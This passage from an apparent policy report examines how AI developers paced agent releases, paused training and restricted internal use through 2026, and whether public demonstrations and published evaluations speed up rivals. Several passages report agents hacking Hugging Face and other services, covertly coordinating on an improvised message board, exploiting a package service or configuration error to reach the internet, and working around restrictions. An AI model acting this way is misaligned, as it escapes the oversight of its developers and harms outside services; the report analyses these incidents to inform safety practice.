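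OpenAI took longer than Anthropic to release its agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report from November 2024 that OpenAI planned to launch Operator in January. In early January, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* reports that Anthropic's "laissez faire" release took some OpenAI employees aback. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for doing the same.

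In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January. OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025, so any delay either came before November or lasted a few weeks at most.

OpenAI first released Operator to subscribers paying $200 a month. Before the launch, outside testers from twenty countries had tried to get around its safeguards, and OpenAI had blocked some websites and ruled out stock trading. In OpenAI's test of 607 tasks involving risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. The caution made Operator less useful. On a standard test that includes harmless requests, it avoided needless refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

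Zaremba had a point, since OpenAI built several layers of defense where Anthropic relied heavily on advice. But Anthropic's customers were developers, who could run the model on an isolated machine, whereas OpenAI was selling to people who would log in to their own email. OpenAI didn't wait for a complete solution either, since some test attacks still worked on its final model.

OpenAI's safety framework did not block Operator. OpenAI rated Operator "Low" for autonomy because a higher rating required success on all the main tasks in a test of self-replication. Operator rented a powerful cloud computer in 60% of attempts, but it never earned money or set up a language model on a new machine.

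In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool in ChatGPT agent and included it in plans costing $20 a month. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High risk in biology and therefore added extra safeguards, but it still released the agent to subscribers.

Google DeepMind also released its browser agent in stages. The Decoder reported in November 2024 that Google was planning a Chrome-based agent, then called Project Jarvis. Google announced it that December as Project Mariner and gave it to a small group of testers. It could act only in the browser tab the user had open, and it asked before buying anything. In May 2025, Google offered it to US subscribers of a plan costing about $250 a month.

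All three companies released their agents in stages, starting with a small or technical audience. High prices are weaker evidence of caution than confirmation prompts are, because high prices also bring in money and ration scarce computing power.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in April 2026, when it withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general customers, who were already paying billions of dollars a year for Claude's coding skills. Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. It gave the model only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix such flaws before attackers did.

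The restriction kept a powerful hacking tool from most potential attackers, but it did not require Anthropic to stop using Claude for its own research. A developer that withholds its best model from the public while using it internally may gain an advantage over its rivals, because they can't use that model to speed up their work.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

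OpenAI described its response in an update on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. The large run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the incident.

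The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was cybersecurity risk. On 7 August, it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that level, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress. It paused some of its work on Astra, perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

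OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total. It said that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

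In September, despite the new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems on 23 October, after barring internet access in frontier training. The second pause lasted about three to seven weeks, depending on when in September it began.

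OpenAI later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause had hurt it competitively. Altman had already said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) that the shift toward safety would be costly but worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly.

### Launching Dots during a slowdown

OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September, the same month it paused training for the second time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using the accounts the user connects. OpenAI first offered them on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

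The launch was compatible with OpenAI's pauses, which covered training and internal research but not work on customer products. There is also a safety argument for treating products differently, because OpenAI's products have safeguards that the Hugging Face agents ran without.

But Dots expose many more people to accidents and prompt injection. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator paused on sensitive websites whenever its user looked away. Twenty months later, the company was slowing the training of its next models but selling customers a more autonomous agent that could start tasks unprompted.

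### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which was Mythos 5's unauthorized actions during the UK institute's test. The company built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, before either incident.

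On 30 November, Amodei announced three more steps in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

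Amodei said that the pretraining delay would give Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, as Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause on releases is likewise meant to let safety and security measures catch up with development, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

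The delay to pretraining and the pause on releases overlap. Anthropic can't release a model it hasn't trained, so the release pause matters only for models it has already pretrained, or if it lasts well into 2027. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it had a new product to sell in the meantime.

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that those companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A reader replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could set the company back more than the pause.

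*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, eleven days after the company went public. Investors didn't seem worried, but a single day's price can't show whether they thought the delay would cost the company little, welcomed the caution or were reacting to something else.

### How much the delays slow AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that this is because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. If f is the share of the lost time that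 Anthropic recovers, then

42 × (1 − f) = 2.5, so f ≈ 0.94

The estimate implies that the company makes up about 94% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates how long the delay will hold things up.

The estimate and Amodei's description can both be right. The next model could reach customers six weeks late, which would hurt Anthropic commercially, while the more dangerous models that come after it arrive almost on time. The estimate also doesn't include any gain in safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the new model will be better protected from its first day of training. For a developer that wants safeguards to catch up with capabilities, a delay that slows progress only slightly is worthwhile if the safeguards improve.

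The 14-day wait could slow progress more, since it applies to every new frontier model. During the wait, researchers have to use the previous model. If the new one would make their work 20% faster, each wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 2.3 days of research

Over ten such models, Anthropic would lose about 23 days. These invented numbers illustrate why a short wait has a modest effect. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

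Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. In both analyses, even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to consider would delay superintelligence by months, not the extra year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would restrict the work that continues while pretraining is delayed.

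### Whether restraint came only at release before 2026

Until 2026, developers' public restraint with agents consisted almost entirely of limits on release. They restricted who could use an agent, made it ask before acting, and blocked certain tasks. These limits protected users but did little to slow the development of longer-running agents. In six months, OpenAI went from a browser agent that needed regular supervision to one that could work on whole tasks.

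The clearest exception is Anthropic's 2024 decision to keep its computer-use model off the internet during training. The restriction did little to limit what the model learned, since it could still operate software it had never seen. OpenAI might have benefited from the same precaution later. Some of its 2026 training environments for agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they included a package service that could reach the internet, and agents exploited it. OpenAI did not bar internet access for all frontier training until October 2026. Anthropic cut off most outbound traffic from its clusters in 2026, which suggests that it had not applied its 2024 rule throughout the company.

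The safety frameworks nominally covered training too, but the checks on computer use and Operator both allowed the work to go ahead. The checks may still have had value, since agents in 2024 and early 2025 were weak and a framework that stopped every model would be useless. But they can't show whether either company would have stopped training a dangerous agent.

In 2026, developers began to limit internal use as well. OpenAI suspended staff access to its long-running model, and within months both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training. The change came late, when the best agents could already do tasks that take a person a day or more.

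### Whether incidents mattered more than frameworks

Incidents set off more of the pauses than capability thresholds did. The Hugging Face break-in, the UK institute's test and the model that reached the internet in September all led to pauses in training. OpenAI also suspended staff access to its long-running agent because a model misbehaved. The Critical threshold contributed to one slowdown, in August, along with the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's November delay came three weeks after the company said it had met its threshold for automated research, but its framework did not automatically require the delay, and no incident prompted it.

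OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not just a response to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The timing only partly supports this, because OpenAI stopped the riskiest runs immediately after the incident, more than two weeks before it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. Altman also said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

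The threshold affected the safeguards OpenAI adopted next. On 7 August, the company extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to all uses of Astra with tools, and it later required its strictest security for work involving the model. OpenAI could learn from an incident that its existing safeguards had failed, and it used the framework to help decide how strong the new ones should be.

Employees may have had an influence too. Nolan reports that some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The statement can't explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which began before the signers published it on 28 July, but it may have made longer pauses easier to defend inside both companies.

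OpenAI's behavior before the Hugging Face break-in is the strongest evidence that the company changed its practice only after a public failure. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after agents overloaded a package service. The team blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first warning.

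In September, by contrast, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for weeks after another model gained limited internet access. By then it had rewritten its rules on when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop or restart a run. The framework alone could not have covered this, because it sets thresholds for what a model is able to do, and the warning signs in May concerned what agents were actually doing.

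OpenAI could also have monitored the agents' written reasoning during the tests in which the break-in began, an easier precaution than a long pause. It already had such monitors on many of its training runs, but not on those tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Counting pauses somewhat understates the effect of frameworks, though. People can see how a developer responds to an incident, but if a threshold leads a developer to add safeguards in time, there may be no incident to point to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what testing showed the model could do, and nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented.

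### What outsiders cannot see

The length of a delay depends on the schedule a company would otherwise have followed, which outsiders rarely know. This makes the reported delays to Operator and Astra hard to measure. Anthropic has given months for its pretraining delay, but outsiders cannot confirm that the company would have been ready to start in November.

A pause may also set a developer back less than it seems. By 11 September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company in that position gives up less by delaying a training run, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but outsiders can't work out from its statements how much it gave up overall.

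Internal use is the hardest level to check. Customers can test a model on its announced release date, but they can't see when staff began using it, how many copies were running or how much of the next model those copies helped to build. Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on a distinction between capabilities research and other work, and only someone inside the company can verify that distinction.

Companies also choose which acts of restraint to publicize. Nolan observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now appear to be competing over which looks more attentive to safety. An undisclosed decision not to build something would leave no public record, so the record can't show that other developers never slowed down, or that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed every such decision.

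Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check some of this, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. They would be most useful if they could publish a training run's planned schedule before the company decides whether to delay it.

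| Level | Case | Limit and duration | Reason | Known or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic's computer use, 2024 | No internet access during training | Precaution | Apparently small |
| Training | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest run still on hold on 26 August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Research delays; monitoring overhead of about 20% |
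| Training | Anthropic, summer 2026 | Pause of several weeks for unreleased models | Two incidents | Not disclosed |
| Training | OpenAI, September to October 2026 | Pause of about three to seven weeks for its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | A real competitive cost, according to OpenAI |
| Training | Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment | Two to three days' delay to dangerous capabilities |
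| Internal use | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | No staff access until new safeguards were ready, then limited access | The model worked around restrictions | Not disclosed |
| Internal use | OpenAI, July 2026 onward | Stop on research runs with code execution or internet tools, lifted case by case | Hugging Face incident | Many Astra workloads still paused in mid-August |
| Internal use | OpenAI, until 23 October 2026 | Pause in use of its most advanced systems | Security overhaul | Included in the cost of the autumn pause |
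| Internal use | Anthropic, from November 2026 | 14-day wait before each new model does capabilities research | Experiment in pacing | Two to four weeks' delay to major milestones if kept up |
| Release | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Public beta for developers | Early start while models were weak | Not disclosed |
| Release | Google's Project Mariner, December 2024 | Small group of testers until May 2025 | Early prototype | Not disclosed |
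| Release | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | Delay of unknown length, then a preview for $200-a-month subscribers with confirmations | Prompt injection and mistakes | More needless refusals |
| Release | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Extra biology safeguards | Precaution under OpenAI's framework | Not disclosed |
| Release | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations only | Hacking ability | Lost sales to general customers |
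| Release | OpenAI's Dots, September 2026 | More expensive plans only, until 2 December | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Release | Anthropic, November 2026 | No general release of new frontier models until filters improve | Risk of misuse | Depends on which models are ready |

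## Whether showing agents in public speeds up rivals

Rivals cannot learn from an agent that its developer keeps private. Anthropic's case for introducing computer use early rested on the assumption that doing so would not make dangerous models arrive much sooner. That assumption has to cover other companies' models too, so the case is weaker if a public demonstration speeds up rivals.

OpenAI and Google were already building similar agents when Anthropic launched its beta, so the beta can't have started their programs. It may have changed their spending or launch dates, but no public document shows that it did. In the clearest recorded case of influence, AutoGPT's developer said a safety evaluation had inspired him.

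### Five ways a demonstration could help a rival

| What the rival gains | How this saves time | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something works | The rival stops doubting and funds the work | A program that began or grew sharply soon after the demonstration |
| Investor and customer demand | Money and staff become easier to get | Plans or budgets that cite the other company's sales |
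| Hints about method | The rival skips experiments that would have failed | A switch from its own approach to the published one |
| A score to beat | Researchers get a shared target | Scores that rise faster on that test than on similar ones |
| Outputs to train on | The rival copies behavior instead of finding it by trial and error | Records of mass queries, or a model that repeats the original's quirks |

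Proof matters only to a company that was in doubt. Suppose a program to build agents costs 30 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. A company that puts the chance of success at p should fund it when

p × 100 > 30, or p > 0.3

A demonstration that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 leads a company to start a program. If p was already 0.5, the company had a program before the demonstration and can at most expand it.

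The order of launches reveals little, because companies with similar models, chips and published research tend to reach the same point at about the same time. Imagine that three companies each launch an agent on a random day in the same year, without influencing each other. The chance that the second launch follows the first within a fraction d of the year is

1 − (1 − d)³

For a three-month gap, d is 0.25 and the chance is 58%. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic's beta, a gap that would be ordinary even if OpenAI had ignored the beta. The programs' start dates are more informative.

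### Who was working on computer use, and when

| Company | Earliest documented work | First public showing |
|---|---|---|
| Adept | January 2022, when the company started | ACT-1, 14 September 2022 |
| Anthropic | Not public | Public beta, 22 October 2024 |
| Google | Examples of agents presented in May 2024 | Project Mariner, December 2024 |
| OpenAI | About 2017, according to a team member; press report in February 2024 | Operator, 23 January 2025 |

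VentureBeat reported that the founders of Adept, a startup, began work in January 2022. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a model that clicked, typed and scrolled in a web browser. In one demonstration, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. Adept described a model trained to use every piece of software as a practical path to general intelligence, so a rival who read the announcement would almost certainly have noticed the idea.

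Anthropic's beta came twenty-five months after Adept showed ACT-1. This suggests that a public demonstration doesn't automatically lead rivals to rush, though ACT-1 was fairly weak proof that agents worked. Adept showed sped-up videos and gave no test scores, and the model used a custom rendering of each web page instead of an ordinary view of the screen.

OpenAI's interest predated Adept. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, traces the project to about 2017. Its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2," after a 2017 OpenAI paper that found a large gap between agents and people. That history doesn't establish continuous work on the project. Better evidence comes from February 2024, when Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts AI Battleground to Software That Operates Devices, Automates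 Tasks* that OpenAI was developing software to take over a customer's device. It would also handle web tasks such as booking flights, according to Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024).

OpenAI launched Operator 351 days after that report and 93 days after Anthropic's beta. Almost three quarters of the time between the report and the launch, and any work OpenAI did before the report, therefore came before Anthropic had shown anything. By mid-November, three weeks after the beta, OpenAI's executives had told staff that Operator would launch in January. The company may have chosen January because of Anthropic, but it was also willing to delay the launch over prompt injection.

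Palazzolo and Efrati described OpenAI as hurrying and linked this to Google and others catching up with ChatGPT. Competition over chatbots was therefore already pushing OpenAI toward agents, and that pressure would have remained even if a company had declined to demonstrate its agent.

The evidence about Google is clearer. It had presented two examples of agents at its developer conference in May 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Jarvis’ AI agent that works in Chrome*. Woo's *Google Preps AI That Takes Over Computers* then revealed that Google was developing a browser agent and planned to preview it as early as December. Bloomberg's *Google to Preview AI That Takes Over PCs, Information Says* (2024) repeated the report on 26 October, four days after Anthropic's beta. Four days is too short to build such an agent, so Google must have started before the beta. Google did preview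 the agent in December, so the beta had no visible effect on the schedule either.

Anthropic credits earlier work on tools and images, and describes a great deal of trial and error before an initial breakthrough, after which progress came quickly. It has not said when it started this research, so OpenAI could have influenced Anthropic rather than the reverse. Anthropic's researchers could read in February 2024, eight months before their own launch, that OpenAI was building such an agent, and a leaked plan can put pressure on a rival without any demonstration.

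### Hints about method and design

Anthropic published some technical hints. It said that accurate pixel counting had been critical and that training on a few simple programs had been enough for the model to operate others. The second hint could have saved a rival months of building practice versions of hundreds of programs.

OpenAI's public description of its method doesn't suggest that it copied Anthropic's. OpenAI applied end-to-end reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model. By July 2025 it could train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual computers at once, and Chu guessed that the computing power had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017. If scale was the main obstacle, a rival's advice about pixels would have saved OpenAI little time. But the description covers ChatGPT agent, which came out six months after Operator, and OpenAI would have no reason to mention anything it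 borrowed.

The resemblance is stronger in the products. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, thought Operator's interface looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration, with a chat panel on the left and the controlled screen on the right. OpenAI may have copied the layout, but a layout is easy to change late in a project, and this one is an obvious way to let a user watch an agent work. A larger difference, Willison noted, was that Anthropic's users had to run the software on their own machines, while OpenAI ran a browser for its customers.

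### OSWorld scores as a target

OSWorld, a test of computer use, gave developers a shared target. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, by XLANG, the research group behind the test, dates its release to April 2024 and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its users. Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% on it. The next-best system in October 2024 was Cradle, according to *Claude Controls Computers*. Anthropic gave Cradle's score as 7.7% in one post and 7.8% in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), which also reported that Claude reached 22.0% when allowed more steps.

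OpenAI treated that result as the one to beat. Its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), published with Operator, reported 38.1%, gave 22.0% as the previous best, and charted Claude's scores alongside its own.

The table shows scores across two revisions of the test. XLANG rebuilt the test as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, and OSWorld 2.0 appeared in 2026 with much longer tasks.

| Developer | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
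|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps (October 2024) | 35.8% (July 2025), 62.9% (October 2025), 72.1% (March 2026), 86.0% (August 2026) | 77.9% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 38.1% (January 2025) | 31.3% (July 2025), 47.3% (GPT-5.2), 75.0% (GPT-5.4) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | – | – | 69.2% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Meta | – | 80.7% (July 2026) | 66.9% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
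| Moonshot AI | – | 63.3% (January 2026), 73.1% (April 2026) | 58.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Alibaba | – | 73.3% (May 2026) | 52.3% (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) |
| ByteDance | – | 53.1% (October 2025), 61.9% (December 2025) | – |

Most of the middle column comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Its dates are those of the official runs, which can come weeks or months after a model's release. The two later OpenAI scores are the company's own, as DevStyler reported them. The last column draws on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) and a similar compilation by Steel.dev.

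Scores in different columns aren't comparable. Operator's model scored 38.1% on the original test but 31.3% in the official run on the rebuilt one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after Operator, scored 35.8% on the rebuilt test. People complete about 72% of the tasks on these first two versions, and the best models now exceed that. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder, with tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It gives agents partial credit for unfinished tasks. Counting only fully completed tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 32.0%.

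Even the results in the last column were measured under different conditions. Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for its Fable 5.1 run, while OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that need no internet connection. As a result, more than one company can claim the lead. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model state-of-the-art on computer use, and TechRadar reported that it scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

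Anthropic's best score on a version of OSWorld rose from 14.9% to 86.0% in 22 months. Published scores like these show that companies compare themselves with each other in public, but not that the comparison made anyone work faster, because general improvements in models would also have raised the scores. To isolate the effect of a target, a researcher could compare progress on OSWorld with progress on a similar test that companies don't advertise. If models improved much faster on OSWorld, the public scores probably drew effort to it, though perhaps at the expense of other work.

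Academics published the OSWorld test six months before Anthropic's beta, so developers would have had it without the beta. If having a shared target speeds up rivals, publishing evaluations is part of the cause.

### Coding agents and personal agents

Coding agents came out in quick succession as well. Anthropic previewed Claude Code on 24 February 2025. OpenAI released the Codex command-line tool on 16 April and a cloud version on 16 May, and Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June. The seven weeks between the first two releases is enough time to write a similar scaffold, but very little time to train a leading model on long coding tasks.

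The companies were competing over coding agents before any of these launches. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that its new model had scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview and with specialized coding agents. Replit was already selling an agent that built applications, so the idea behind Claude Code was not new. OpenAI and Google published the code of their command-line tools, so anyone could study the scaffolds, though not the training behind the models.

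Showing agents in public more plausibly speeds up rivals by revealing demand. Claude Code's annualized sales grew more than fivefold between February and June 2026. Even without a technical paper, sales like these could justify more staff and computing power for coding agents at any competitor. This effect comes from many months of successful sales, so keeping the first demonstration private would have delayed it but not prevented it.

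OpenAI and Meta launched their personal agents too close together in 2026 for one to have prompted the other's development. OpenAI launched Dots in September. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), which puts Muse's launch in early September. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, six weeks after Zuckerberg announced the figure. Fortune described that step as part of a fight between the two companies. Meta's success may have hurried it, but OpenAI could also have planned from the start to expand access gradually. If Meta's success did have an effect, it was on how many people got an existing agent, and there is no sign that it sped up research.

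### The argument over publishing evaluations

People who study AI risk have argued most about evaluations of what agents can do, which are a less obvious kind of demonstration. Evaluators publish the results so that governments and developers can prepare, but rivals can read them too.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from the acceleration it causes. He was referring to test tasks, results, discussions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and details of agent design that are hard to separate from the results.

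He thought better understanding could realistically cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, then by his ratio the acceleration would add back 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, for a net reduction of 1.6 to 1.8 points. He would have to be wrong by a factor of at least five for publication to do more harm than good.

Showing agents in public can help developers and governments understand what models can do. Developers who underestimate their models invest too little in security. Even a careful developer can go wrong if, for example, it wrongly believes that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments tend to react to dangerous capabilities only once they know about them.

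Christiano expected little acceleration for several reasons. The people pushing AI forward fastest already understood the models well, so publication mostly informed outsiders. They were also pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add less and less. He doubted that particular ideas depended on one source, since people had discovered chain-of-thought reasoning several times within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Finally, he expected the overhang effect to cancel out some of the acceleration.

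AutoGPT is the best evidence that showing agents in public speeds up rivals. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and OpenAI's report on the model briefly described the tests. AutoGPT's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, told the team that this description had inspired the project. ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have emerged soon anyway, since developers had independently created LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, before ARC Evals' work came out.

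When ARC Evals published a fuller report on agents in August 2023, it removed the complete transcripts and the detailed accounts of what its agents did well and badly. The team's best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk and that most stakeholders would approve. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns and there had been little public debate, so the team chose to be cautious. It offered to share some of the material privately with AI developers and policymakers, and let safety researchers ask for access.

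The decision to remove transcripts would not have stopped AutoGPT. Richards had read only a short description, from which he learned that people were building such agents but little about how. Removing transcripts withholds hints about method, but the published conclusion still proves that such agents can be built. AutoGPT got a lot of attention but rarely finished a large task. Its effect on later agents depends on how much investment that attention attracted, which nobody has measured.

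Christiano's ratio also shouldn't be applied to product launches, which have a different balance of benefits and drawbacks. An evaluation informs governments and the public at little commercial gain to anyone. A launch may also teach outsiders something, but it creates revenue, competition and outputs that others can copy.

### A survey of safety researchers

In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models, including agents, could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

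Cotra also worried about the unilateralist's curse. If 30 people can each launch a project alone, and 29 of them judge it harmful, the one optimist can still go ahead. Actions that need only one supporter will therefore happen too often unless people check what the others think. She asked 47 people whether her funding program would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else the money could buy, and 30 replied.

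| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less settled. Sixteen instinctively liked the idea, while 11 felt torn or found it complicated. Most said they had thought about the issue independently instead of deferring to others.

Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He feared that evaluations could create a false sense of security by missing the most important problems. He thought even a good evaluation might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for responding if it revealed a dangerous capability. He would have preferred immediate limits on AI capabilities.

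Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine, but that a $5 million run training a leading model in many different game environments would be bad because it would directly advance research on agency. AI companies later paid for much larger training runs of that kind themselves.

Cotra picked relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and different schools of thought, and the respondents included Christiano and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had disagreed with the majority, its 25 members would still be 53% of the 47 people in the group. The choice of group matters more, because people who had built careers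 around AI risk might value warnings more, or fear acceleration more, than other machine-learning researchers or the public.

The survey also measured opinion about one funding program. It can't show whether published evaluations speed up rivals, and it didn't ask about releasing an agent. Its favorable majority dates from 2023, when agents mostly failed, so it doesn't settle what evaluators should publish now that agents help build their successors.

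### What Anthropic withheld in 2026

The same dispute arose again in November 2026 over METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

Rivals can already learn from the published conclusion that using AI heavily in research seems to pay off. As with ARC Evals in 2023, the redactions can mainly protect the details of how to do it. Those details may be much more valuable today, because they come from inside a leading company and concern the process that produces better models. Christiano's argument was about what existing systems can do, which outsiders need to know and rivals mostly know already, so it gives less support to publishing evidence about how a developer organizes its research.

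Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy. It was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and it stood to benefit from keeping useful methods from its competitors, whether or not those methods were dangerous. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team, would have preferred to publish more. Anthropic's explanation may well be sincere, but readers can't tell whether a redaction slows a dangerous race or protects the company's business.

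Secrecy also harms safety, because people outside Anthropic can't properly check METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, and governments might want to act on that estimate. Anthropic could share the evidence METR saw with officials who agree to keep it confidential. METR could also state, for each redaction, whether it agrees that the passage would help a rival.

### Training on a rival's outputs

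Redacting a report does nothing to prevent distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For agents, the most useful outputs are records of completed tasks that show each action the agent took.

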